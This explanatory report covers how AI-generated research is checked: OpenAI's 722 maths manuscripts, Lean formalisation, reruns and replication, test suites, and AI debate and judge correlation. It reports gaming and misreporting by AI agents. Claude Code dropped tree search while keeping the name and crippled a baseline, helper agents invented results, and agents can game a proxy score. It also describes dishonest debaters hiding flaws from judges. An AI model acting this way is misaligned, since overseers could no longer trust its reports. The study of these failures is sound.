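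### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It put them all in a public repository at once, unlike the Yang–Mills proof that it announced later that month. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts, which is probably why Eigner and colleagues count 719. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) calls 722 the initial number.

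About 42 percent of the "top-line results" have Lean formalisations, according to the repository, which would be about 156 of the 372 families. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) applies the percentage to all 722 manuscripts, which would give about 303, but the smaller number fits the repository's wording better. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) also counts by problem. It reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent.

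Those 372 families cover about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. Leech and colleagues point out that this is well below the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. A difference between the two sets of problems could be enough to explain the gap.

A sign error caused the withdrawals by invalidating an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying hypotheses and updating a citation, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported. *Primes between 8th powers?* puts the number of corrections at 12, perhaps because its count dates from a different day or leaves out minor changes.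 OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

The withdrawn and revised manuscripts together make up 2.4 percent of the release. This is not an error rate, because it includes only what OpenAI had found within days and does not come from a random sample.

Mistakes may be far more common than that. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checker, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after revision. If three quarters of such papers contained a mistake, all eleven papers in a random sample would contain one only about 4 percent of the time. These eleven were not a random sample, since each claimed progress on a central problem, and such proofs may be unusually long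 and difficult. Still, the result suggests that many AI-written proofs contain mistakes even when their theorems are true.

Mistakes do more damage when manuscripts depend on one another. One claimed result, which answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, is that no program can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues report that the proof relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release, so an error in either could invalidate it. A formal proof removes this risk only if it includes the proofs of the results it relies on. If it assumes those results instead, the kernel confirms only that the theorem follows from them.

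Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have cut the first batch by more than half and given readers the safest results first. Readers would still have had to check that the formal statements matched the original problems, which nobody had confirmed as of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues.

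The best-supported result is probably a claimed proof by OpenAI's model that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The formal statement uses the definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and is only nine lines long, which leaves little room for a hidden mistake in it. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the Lean check.

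Other formal statements are less reassuring. One manuscript in the collection, *HyperbolicObstruction*, requires a two-dimensional *simplicial complex*, a shape built from triangles. The Lean version leaves out "two-dimensional", as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation and Qiu and colleagues point out. Dropping this requirement strengthens a theorem that every such complex has some property, but weakens a theorem that some such complex lacks it, because a three-dimensional example would then be enough.

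Independent checking has been slow. Xie surveyed 38 families on prominent problems and recorded 19 as having a formal proof of the main result, but he inspected two of those only partially and ran none of the Lean code. The repository's own catalogue lists the review status of its formalisations as "unchecked". Infobae reported that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant, and that only one had a formal proof.

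It will probably take even longer to understand the proofs. *Primes between 8th powers?* describes most of the manuscripts as unreadable and fit for immediate rejection by a journal. Xie is more hopeful. He used AI to read one family after another and pick out lemmas and constructions that might be useful elsewhere. In a separate manuscript, he uses one of those lemmas to obtain a new lower bound on the size of certain circuits. Mathematicians can therefore take ideas from a proof before anyone has checked all of it, as long as they check the part they use.

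### How people check the statement

An expert can read the formal statement and compare it with the claim in words. She also has to read the definitions it uses, because one of them may be missing a condition, but she can usually skip the proofs. The main theorem of one Lean project on Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles, rests on 227 definitions and results. Qiu and colleagues report that software reduced the number she would have to read to 14.

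If checking the statement of each main result takes a specialist ten hours, she could check all 156 formalised families in 1,560 hours, or less than a year of full-time work. Refereeing 156 long proofs at 400 hours each would take 62,400 hours. These hours are assumptions, but even if they were off by a factor of ten, reading statements would still take far less time than reading proofs. Checking whether the code follows the paper's argument takes much longer, because somebody has to follow both proofs. Bastounis and colleagues call that work "delicate and highly time consuming", and they documented only two mismatches.

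A second person can instead write the formal statement again from the original source, without looking at the existing version. If somebody then proves in Lean that the two versions are equivalent, a careless slip in one of them is unlikely. This requires another expert's time and a proof of equivalence. The check fails if both people misread the source in the same way, and Eigner and colleagues warn that AI systems can also share a misreading.

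The easiest way to get an independent formal statement of a problem is to use one written before anyone looked for the proof. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of formal statements of open problems, invites people to report and correct faulty ones. If an AI company proves a statement from such a collection exactly as written, nobody can suspect the company of adjusting the statement to suit the proof.

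*Test lemmas* are small facts that should follow from a correct definition. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, an AI system translates "there are infinitely many odd numbers" but confuses "odd" with "prime". The result compiles because there are also infinitely many primes. A test lemma stating that 9 has the property would expose the mistake, since 9 is odd but not prime. In the bank example, a test that depositing 3 and withdrawing 5 leaves −2 would fail. Such tests take minutes when the objects are simple, but a definition from advanced geometry may have no easy examples to test.

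A checker can also remove one assumption and run the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumption was unnecessary. The theorem may then be stronger than its author realised, or the statement may have lost its intended meaning. *OpenFrontiers* uses AI reviewers to look for such faults in its benchmark problems. One compares each statement with the source clause by clause, while another looks for a loophole that makes the statement easy to prove or refute.

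| Check | What it finds well | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Missing conditions, wrong definitions | Consequences of Lean's conventions that the reader has forgotten | Hours of a specialist who knows both the subject and Lean |
| Independent formalisation | Slips by one translator | A misreading that both translators share | A second specialist and a proof of equivalence |
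| Test lemmas | Definitions that give wrong answers in known cases | Errors outside the tested cases | Minutes for simple objects, much more for advanced ones |
| Removing assumptions | Assumptions that the proof does not use | An assumption that is wrong but still necessary | Mostly computing time |

AI reviewers can reduce the amount that specialists have to read. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 formal statements from 18 Lean projects, of which 110 did not match their source. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7 percent correctly, compared with 56 percent for a reviewer that always answered "does not match". Another AI model proposed the reference answers, and a person reviewed only the cases that model was unsure of, so the true accuracy may differ somewhat.

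Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong and that the reviewer is equally accurate on right and wrong ones. At this accuracy, it would flag about 41 of the wrong statements and 164 of the correct ones. A specialist would then read 205 statements instead of 1,000, but about nine wrong ones would go unchecked. That might be acceptable for routine lemmas, but not for a famous theorem that hundreds of papers will cite.

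Meta relied mainly on AI for this kind of check in the spring of 2026, when it announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The library contained 45,000 declarations that Lean had accepted. Lean users quickly found serious faults. One, Jack McCarthy, found no accurate translation among the statements that Meta counted as formalised in one of the books. Another found that the algebraic geometry statements Meta had proved were already in Mathlib.

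Specialists caught these errors because they know textbook material well. Checking a new theorem with new definitions would take longer, which is a good reason to build formal statements from Mathlib wherever possible. Many people use Mathlib's definitions, so a mistake in one is more likely to be noticed. But a mistake that everyone missed would affect every theorem that depends on it, so additions to Mathlib deserve the most careful reading.

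## Checking experiments, data analysis and engineering designs

A Lean file contains everything a computer needs to check a theorem. The claim that an additive makes batteries last longer can't be fully checked from any file, because it is partly about batteries that nobody has made yet. Even a scientist who has recorded 40 measurements perfectly can be wrong about what the next one will show.

Lean can check the reasoning from measurements to a conclusion if somebody first writes down the assumptions. Suppose a box holds 50 balls, 40 of them black, and a woman draws ten black balls in a row. The probability that the next ball is black is 30/40, or 75 percent, if she kept the ten out of the box, and 40/50, or 80 percent, if she put each one back. Lean would accept a proof of either figure from the matching assumption, so somebody has to find out whether she put the balls back.

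In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) describe a system they built in which an AI agent proposes the assumptions, a scientist accepts or rejects them, and Lean checks the rest. In four small tasks, such as predicting how fast a cup of coffee cools, the scientist had to read at most 97 lines, while the full proofs ran to as many as 428. But they acknowledge that most science works in the other direction, because a theory predicts the observations and no number of correct predictions proves it.

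### Three ways to get a wrong result

Code can run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. Suppose five battery cells with a new additive last 490, 500, 500, 510 and 1,500 charges, and ordinary cells last about 500. The research plan calls for the median, the middle value, so that one odd cell can't decide the result. The median is 500, which gives no sign that the additive helps. But the AI agent's code takes the mean, gets 700, and reports a 40 percent improvement.

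In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw larger versions of this mistake when they had AI agents attempt four machine-learning projects, from idea to finished paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work, and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. One plan combined a planning method called tree search with a model of an unpredictable environment. Training completed less than 1 percent of the required steps in an hour. Claude Code then replaced the tree search with a simpler method but kept "tree search" in the name.

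In another project, Claude Code rebuilt an existing program for comparison but fed it zeros in place of the rewards it was supposed to learn from. The rebuilt program performed 95 percent below the original's established level, so beating it would not have been evidence of progress. An evaluating agent noticed both the missing tree search and the weak comparison. A third project failed partly because the coding model kept returning to outdated software for the card game Hanabi.

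The fourth project tested whether a chatbot's answers vary more when a user is trying to trick it into ignoring its safety training. Detection based on this variation missed 85 to 98 percent of such attempts, and the agents turned the project into a paper on why the method fails. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper. Four projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models date from 2025.

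Reporting only the best of many runs can produce a false finding even if every calculation is right. Scientists often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 percent of the time. Suppose an agent tests 20 additives, none of which has any effect. Each test has a 95 percent chance of correctly finding no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find no effect is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The chance of at least one false finding is therefore about 64 percent, and the agent can write a paper about an additive that appeared to work and leave out the other 19.

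Readers who know about the other 19 attempts can correct for them by dividing the threshold by 20, to 0.25 percent, which brings the chance of any false finding back down to about 5 percent. But AI makes extra attempts cheap. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early system, The AI Scientist, produced complete papers for about $15 each, so 20 would cost about $300.

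An agent can also raise a score without getting closer to the goal. Suppose a company wants longer-lasting batteries and scores each design by the share of its capacity left after 500 charges. Charging the cells only halfway slows their wear, so an agent that tries many designs and keeps the highest-scoring one could easily choose a battery that does this. The battery would score very well but deliver half as much energy per charge.

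### Rerunning the code

The easiest check is to run the agent's code again on the same data. This can reveal missing files, invented numbers and results that appear only with one lucky *seed*, the number that starts a program's random choices. It doesn't reveal a wrong method; the battery code, for example, will return 700 every time. Rerunning the code usually takes little more than computing time, though a large experiment may need hundreds of processor hours.

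Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, looked at which records 24 automated research systems make public.

| Record | Systems that release or report it | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) | Run the analysis again |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) | Give another agent the same instructions |
| How the result was selected | 16 (67%) | Allow for the attempts that were left out |
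| Seeds or execution logs | 9 (38%) | Reproduce a particular run |
| Any check that the result is new | 9 (38%) | Judge the claim of novelty |

Ding and colleagues did not test whether the code still runs, so the share of systems that outsiders could rerun may be well below 83 percent. The figure for selection is also rough, because a second person who classified ten of the systems from their abstracts alone agreed with the first on only six. If the selection figure is right, readers of results from eight of the systems can't tell whether they are looking at the only attempt or the best of 20.

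### Starting again from the raw data

An analyst can write her own code to reanalyze the raw measurements. This works best if she knows the research question but hasn't seen the agent's program, since she might otherwise copy its mistake. In the battery example, she would take the median and find no improvement. She can't detect a faulty instrument or missing battery cells that the agent left out of the file. The check takes a specialist days or weeks, and the owner has to share the data.

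Scientists used this check on the best-known claim from an autonomous laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that plans recipes, mixes and heats powders, and identifies the products. The paper reported that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, according to Chemistry World.

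A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compares that pattern with the one expected for the target material. But a mixture of two crystal structures can produce a pattern that looks like a new material, as the science magazine Helix explains.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, pointed to "very serious problems" with the paper soon after it appeared. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton later led a reanalysis, which concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that in many cases the lab had made a known compound in which two metals share the same positions at random, and its software had mistaken it for a predicted compound in which each metal has its own positions.

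Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, defended the laboratory's success in making compounds with the right ingredients. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported that he conceded a person could analyse the diffraction patterns better.

In January 2026, the team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) published *Author Correction* in response to the concerns about identification and novelty. According to Helix, they had inspected the patterns by hand, found that 12 percent of the identifications did not hold up, and reduced their claim to 36 compounds. A second-hand summary, Briefly's *Author Correction*, describes the other cases as inconclusive, so some of those compounds may exist. According to the same summary, "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of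 inorganic materials*.

The team's own reanalysis confirmed most of the identifications but not the claim of novelty. The correction took more than two years, compared with 17 days for the robots' work. Palgrave could examine the evidence in detail because the team had shared its diffraction data.

### Testing on data the system never saw

Before an agent starts work, a scientist can hold back part of the data and use it only to test the finished result. This *held-out test* catches memorised answers and most lucky findings. A useless additive that passed one test by luck has only a 5 percent chance of passing again on fresh cells. If the agent that tested 20 useless additives had to retest its winner, the chance of a false finding would fall from 64 percent to about 3 percent.

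The half-charged battery would pass a held-out test, however, because the new cells would be scored in the same misleading way. Held-out data from the same faulty instrument would also share its fault. The test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because an agent that sees its score and revises its work 20 times has again picked the best of 20 attempts. A held-out test also requires either setting aside data that the agent then can't learn from, perhaps 20 cells out of 100, or paying for new measurements.

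*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to whole research questions. It used the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

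Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus processors to run experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' two papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faults on rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. The main problems were poor choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. Rerunning the code would not have exposed these problems.

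On the second question, the agent considered six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A simple calculation supports his criticism. If each small experiment had only a 20 percent chance of detecting a method that works, all six would fail about a quarter of the time even if all six methods worked (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

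Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when test results contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

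This is a small study, and its graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The team also discloses that some of its core members were known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. When the team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, many of the same faults appeared, although that agent did find real data to test on. Newer models have come out since, and anyone with access to unpublished papers and willing authors could test whether those models have better judgement.

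### Repeating the experiment

Someone who makes new samples with her own equipment can find errors that reanalysing the original data will not reveal, such as a miscalibrated furnace or a contaminated powder. But if she repeats the original recipe and measurements exactly, she will miss any flaw in them. Repeating an experiment costs about as much as doing it the first time, and sometimes more, because she has to learn the technique.

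A failed repeat is also hard to interpret. If a real effect shows up in 80 percent of experiments of a certain size, one repeat would miss it 20 percent of the time, but two independent repeats would both miss it only 4 percent of the time. A funder who wants a clear answer may have to pay for several repeats or a larger one.

A robotic laboratory can repeat its own experiments overnight at little extra cost. Repeating them will expose a bad batch of powder, but not a furnace that runs 30 degrees too hot, because the repeats will have the same error. To detect that error, someone has to repeat the experiment in a different furnace.

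Later autonomous laboratories have added their own checks. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed AutoLabs, an AI system that turns a scientist's goal into instructions for a laboratory robot. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the system checks its own work but still needs an expert. Checking the instructions can prevent a wasted experiment, but it can't show that the robot has identified the product correctly.

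Ding and colleagues found nine systems in which results feed back into the next step. Only one of them, CAMEO, used a physical measurement to decide what to try next. CAMEO is a materials system from 2020 that uses no language model. A newer system, ChatBattery, used laboratory synthesis only to confirm its final candidate. Both systems tested results physically, but an outside laboratory would provide much stronger evidence by remaking a random sample of the claimed materials.

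### What a test suite establishes

Engineers can check a design against a list of things it should do. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, he relied heavily on this kind of check when moving Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, a job too large for anyone to review line by line. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how Claude agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and Claude, so he is not an independent source.

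The port added more than a million lines. Someone reading 400 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, well over a working year, to read them. Sumner read some of the output himself, had other Claude agents review the code, and ran Bun's existing test suite. The suite has about a million assertions, each comparing what the program does with what it should do.

These tests are better evidence than tests an agent writes for its own code, because Bun's developers already had them before the port began. They are written in TypeScript and work with either version, so the new code had to pass the same tests as the old code, as long as the agents did not alter them.

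Passing the tests shows only that the program behaves correctly in the cases somebody thought to test. A function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028, but give the wrong answer for 2100. Before the port, Bun's developers ran the test suite and a tool that detects memory errors on every change, but they still had to fix at least 13 crashes and memory leaks in a single release.

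Rust's compiler closes part of this gap. It rejects any ordinary Rust code that would use memory after releasing it, whether or not a test covers that case. For this kind of error, the compiler's role is similar to that of Lean's kernel. But programmers can mark sections as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check, and the port contained such sections. In one case, the code compiled although it released memory that another library was still using. A reviewing agent found the error before Sumner merged the code.

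A port is also an unusually easy design to test, because the old program provides an answer for every input. Engineers can give both versions the same random inputs and investigate each difference. They can't do this for a new kind of engine designed by an AI system, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

### Use in the field

People will use a design under conditions that nobody listed. Widespread use often exposes rare faults, since a crash that occurs in one session in a million will probably occur at least once in several million. But users may not notice a calculation that is slightly wrong, and slow damage can take years to appear. Users also suffer much of the harm when a design fails.

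By July 2026, the Rust version of Bun was already running inside Claude Code. Willison (2026) found this by searching the copy on his computer, and concluded that the Rust version was in use on millions of devices. If the port had broken something that Claude Code often does, many people would probably have noticed. They would have been less likely to notice problems in the parts of Bun that Claude Code doesn't use.

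Anthropic can send out a repaired version of a program within hours. A wing can't be repaired in flight, so aviation regulators require evidence that an airliner is strong enough before it carries passengers. Under US and European rules, its structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds. Manufacturers calculate whether a new wing will do so, and often also bend a full-size one until it breaks. In a test in February 2006, an Airbus A380 wing broke just short of the required load. Airbus strengthened the design, and regulators certified the aircraft that December.

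A load test works equally well for a wing designed by an engineer and one designed by an AI system, because nobody has to follow the designer's reasoning. The test covers only one wing in new condition, so manufacturers also flex another airframe for months to imitate years of flights. These tests are far too expensive to run on every candidate design. If an AI system proposes a thousand wings, the manufacturer will choose one by simulation and load only that one until it breaks.

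For the most critical flight software, regulators want to know what the tests cover as well as whether the program passes them. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, developers must link their tests to written requirements and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests for this, while trying every combination would take 1,024. A count of assertions, such as Bun's million, doesn't show what the tests cover.

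Certification can still fail if it rests on a wrong assumption. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within seconds. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. A simulator test with ordinary pilots and all the alarms sounding might have exposed the mistake before the crashes.

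## Using AI systems to check AI results

Specialists have too little time for most of the checks described so far. If other AI systems do these checks instead, a person has to decide whether to believe the checking system, and may know less about the subject than it does.

A person checking an AI system's answer may not need to know more than the system does. An amateur can't tell whether a professional's move in the board game Go is good, but if two professionals finish the game, she can count the score and see who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using AI systems in a similar way. One system would defend an answer, another would attack it, and a person would decide which had won. Developers would train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a contest is harder than refuting a lie.

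### Questioning someone who knows more

Computer scientists have studied the underlying problem since the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. Suppose a man says he can taste the difference between two wines, and his friend can't. She tosses a coin where he can't see it, pours one wine for heads and the other for tails, and asks him which it is. If he is only guessing, his chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. She can therefore confirm that he tastes a difference she can't taste herself.

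In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can check computations far too long for it to run by questioning the system that ran them, as long as the computations need only a reasonable amount of memory. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that these methods work only for mathematically precise questions. Somebody has to judge whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw, and the main theorems about interactive proofs fail for computations that depend on such judgements. Debate between two AI systems can still work, because one system looks for the faulty step in the other's argument and a person has to judge only that step.

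### A debate about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues use counting prime numbers as an example. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64. Suppose one AI system, the prover, gives the answer 19. In each round, it has to divide the disputed range in half and give a count for each half. The other system, the critic, then picks which half to dispute.

| Round | The prover claims | The critic disputes |
|---|---|---|
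| 1 | 11 primes from 1 to 32, 8 from 33 to 64 | 33 to 64 |
| 2 | 4 from 33 to 48, 4 from 49 to 64 | 49 to 64 |
| 3 | 2 from 49 to 56, 2 from 57 to 64 | 49 to 56 |
| 4 | 1 from 49 to 52, 1 from 53 to 56 | 49 to 52 |
| 5 | 1 from 49 to 50, none from 51 to 52 | 49 to 50 |
| 6 | 49 is prime, 50 is not | 49 |

The judge checks that the two counts in each round add up to the disputed total, and then that 49 is 7 × 7. The prover can't hide the error by moving it from one half to the other, because if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. If the prover had claimed 18 and counted correctly throughout, the critic would have ended up disputing a number that the prover had described correctly. A range of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds.

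The prover can also write out the whole calculation at the start and let the critic point to one faulty step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge then has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a calculation with *s* elementary logical steps. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step the critic means and three give that step's result and its two inputs.

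### When the critic can't find the flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested AI debate with people in all the roles and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known to be composite although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it has no prime factors picks some number X, then asserts that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one assertion must be false, but an honest opponent can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat a debate, because the judge could see how much harder factoring is than testing for a factor. But for every physics question they studied, they were able to build similar arguments that they couldn't tell from honest ones.

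One remedy, in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is to make the prover write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, but this may be impossible if the argument is too long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the critic give a probability that each part is true, without having to name the flaw. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. If neither side can find the flaw, the critic wins. The drawback is that correct arguments also lose if a slight shift in the probabilities would change their conclusion. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper.

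Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain why such fragile arguments are a problem. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so the prover is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that checks ten of the 66 at random has only about a 4 percent chance of missing all the errors. But if the prover says that 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, a prover that relies on such a narrow majority loses.

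That rule is sensible for evidence that people have to weigh, but it suits long proofs badly because one false step can ruin the whole argument. If a proof matters enough, it is better to write it in Lean.

### Which research claims suit a debate

A debate can replace a full expert check only if the claim breaks into parts that a person can check, the critic can find the flaw, and the judge decides the last step correctly. Research claims vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

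| Claim | Does it break into checkable parts? | Can the critic find a flaw? | Can the judge decide the last step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a long calculation | Yes | Usually, by repeating the calculation | Yes |
| Long proof in ordinary language | Usually | Not reliably | Yes, if the step is small enough |
| Conclusion from many published studies | Yes | Yes, if it doesn't depend on one or two studies | Usually, though experts may disagree |
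| Performance of a new material | Only the analysis | Only if the flaw shows in the records | Not without a measurement |
| Long-term safety of a drug | Only the existing evidence | Not before the effects appear | Not yet |

Reviews of published studies may be the most promising use outside mathematics. In an example from the 2023 paper, an AI system, the prover, reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study on the grounds that its method was flawed. The prover must state how likely people are to agree, such as 75 percent. If the critic objects, the judge shows only that study to several people, so nobody has to reread the others. The prover wins if roughly three quarters of them see the flaw.

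Debate between AI systems is less suitable for checking laboratory results because the decisive evidence is often outside the debate. Irving and colleagues note that two systems can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Similarly, two systems could argue at length about a battery measurement without discovering that the instrument was faulty.

The judge can also be wrong. If she consistently misunderstands some kind of question, a dishonest prover has a reason to steer the debate towards it, and the 2023 paper leaves open how to prevent this. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the honest side could often win only if the judge was at least 99 percent confident about a small step, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

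So far, the theory is much more developed than the experiments. In Irving and colleagues' first test, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit recognised 59.4 percent of the digits. This rose to 88.9 percent when two competing systems chose the pixels. Li and colleagues report that later studies gave some evidence that debate helps weaker language models judge stronger ones. Neither kind of test is close to checking a new material or a thousand-page proof.

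### How often AI checkers are wrong

Most AI checking is simpler than a debate. A model reads the work and gives a verdict, and people sometimes combine several models' verdicts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how often models pick the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table also includes Qiu and colleagues' test of formal statements, which is covered in the section on mathematics.

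| Study | Checkers | Task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Better of two answers, general test | 8% on average |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same three | Better of two answers, safety test | 29% on average |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models | Better of two answers, general test | 34% on average |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | How two sentences are related | 28% to 36% |
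| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | Does a formal statement match its source? | 17% |

The same three models made more than three times as many mistakes on one test as on the other, so a low error rate in one field doesn't reliably predict a low rate in another. Kohli's error rates are high partly because the questions are ambiguous. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, and deliberately included many questions on which they disagreed.

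Only Qiu and colleagues' task is part of checking research. The evidence so far doesn't allow a fair comparison between AI systems and people at checking whole papers. Nearly all the human reviewers missed a planted flaw, and the AI checker OSVerify found a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, but they checked different papers. OSVerify's results also don't show how many other mistakes it missed in those preprints.

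Authors may also learn to satisfy an AI checker without improving their work. You et al. describe a 2024 trial at the NeurIPS conference in which an AI assistant helped authors complete a checklist on good practice. The assistant improved compliance, but authors could get past it with made-up justifications. An author who can query the checker without limit could also keep rewording a weak claim until it passes.

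### When two checkers miss the same error

A second checker helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each misses a share *q* of all errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is then

q² + ρq(1 − q).

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, 1 percent of errors get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent get past both (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055), so the second checker catches 45 percent of the errors the first one missed. If the correlation is 1, the second checker catches none of them.

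Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the general test. At an error rate of 8 percent, the formula gives a probability of about 4.8 percent that two of these models are both wrong, compared with 0.64 percent if their errors were independent.

Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's own Gemini models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrate weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. Using another company's model for a second opinion is therefore reasonable, but that opinion isn't independent.

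*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically to make decisions also tended to be wrong in the same places, so using a different kind of system as the checker may not solve the problem.

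Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation. When the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so even perfect models would seem to share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key made little difference for a group of weaker judges. The effect could be much larger for models that are marked wrong only 8 percent of the time.

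Adding more checkers soon stops helping. For *n* checkers with an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent ones as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The nine were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and wrong on 29 of those, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli's figure for human annotators was about 5.8 votes, which suggests that people's mistakes overlap less. But the answer key also came from human votes, which favours people in this comparison.

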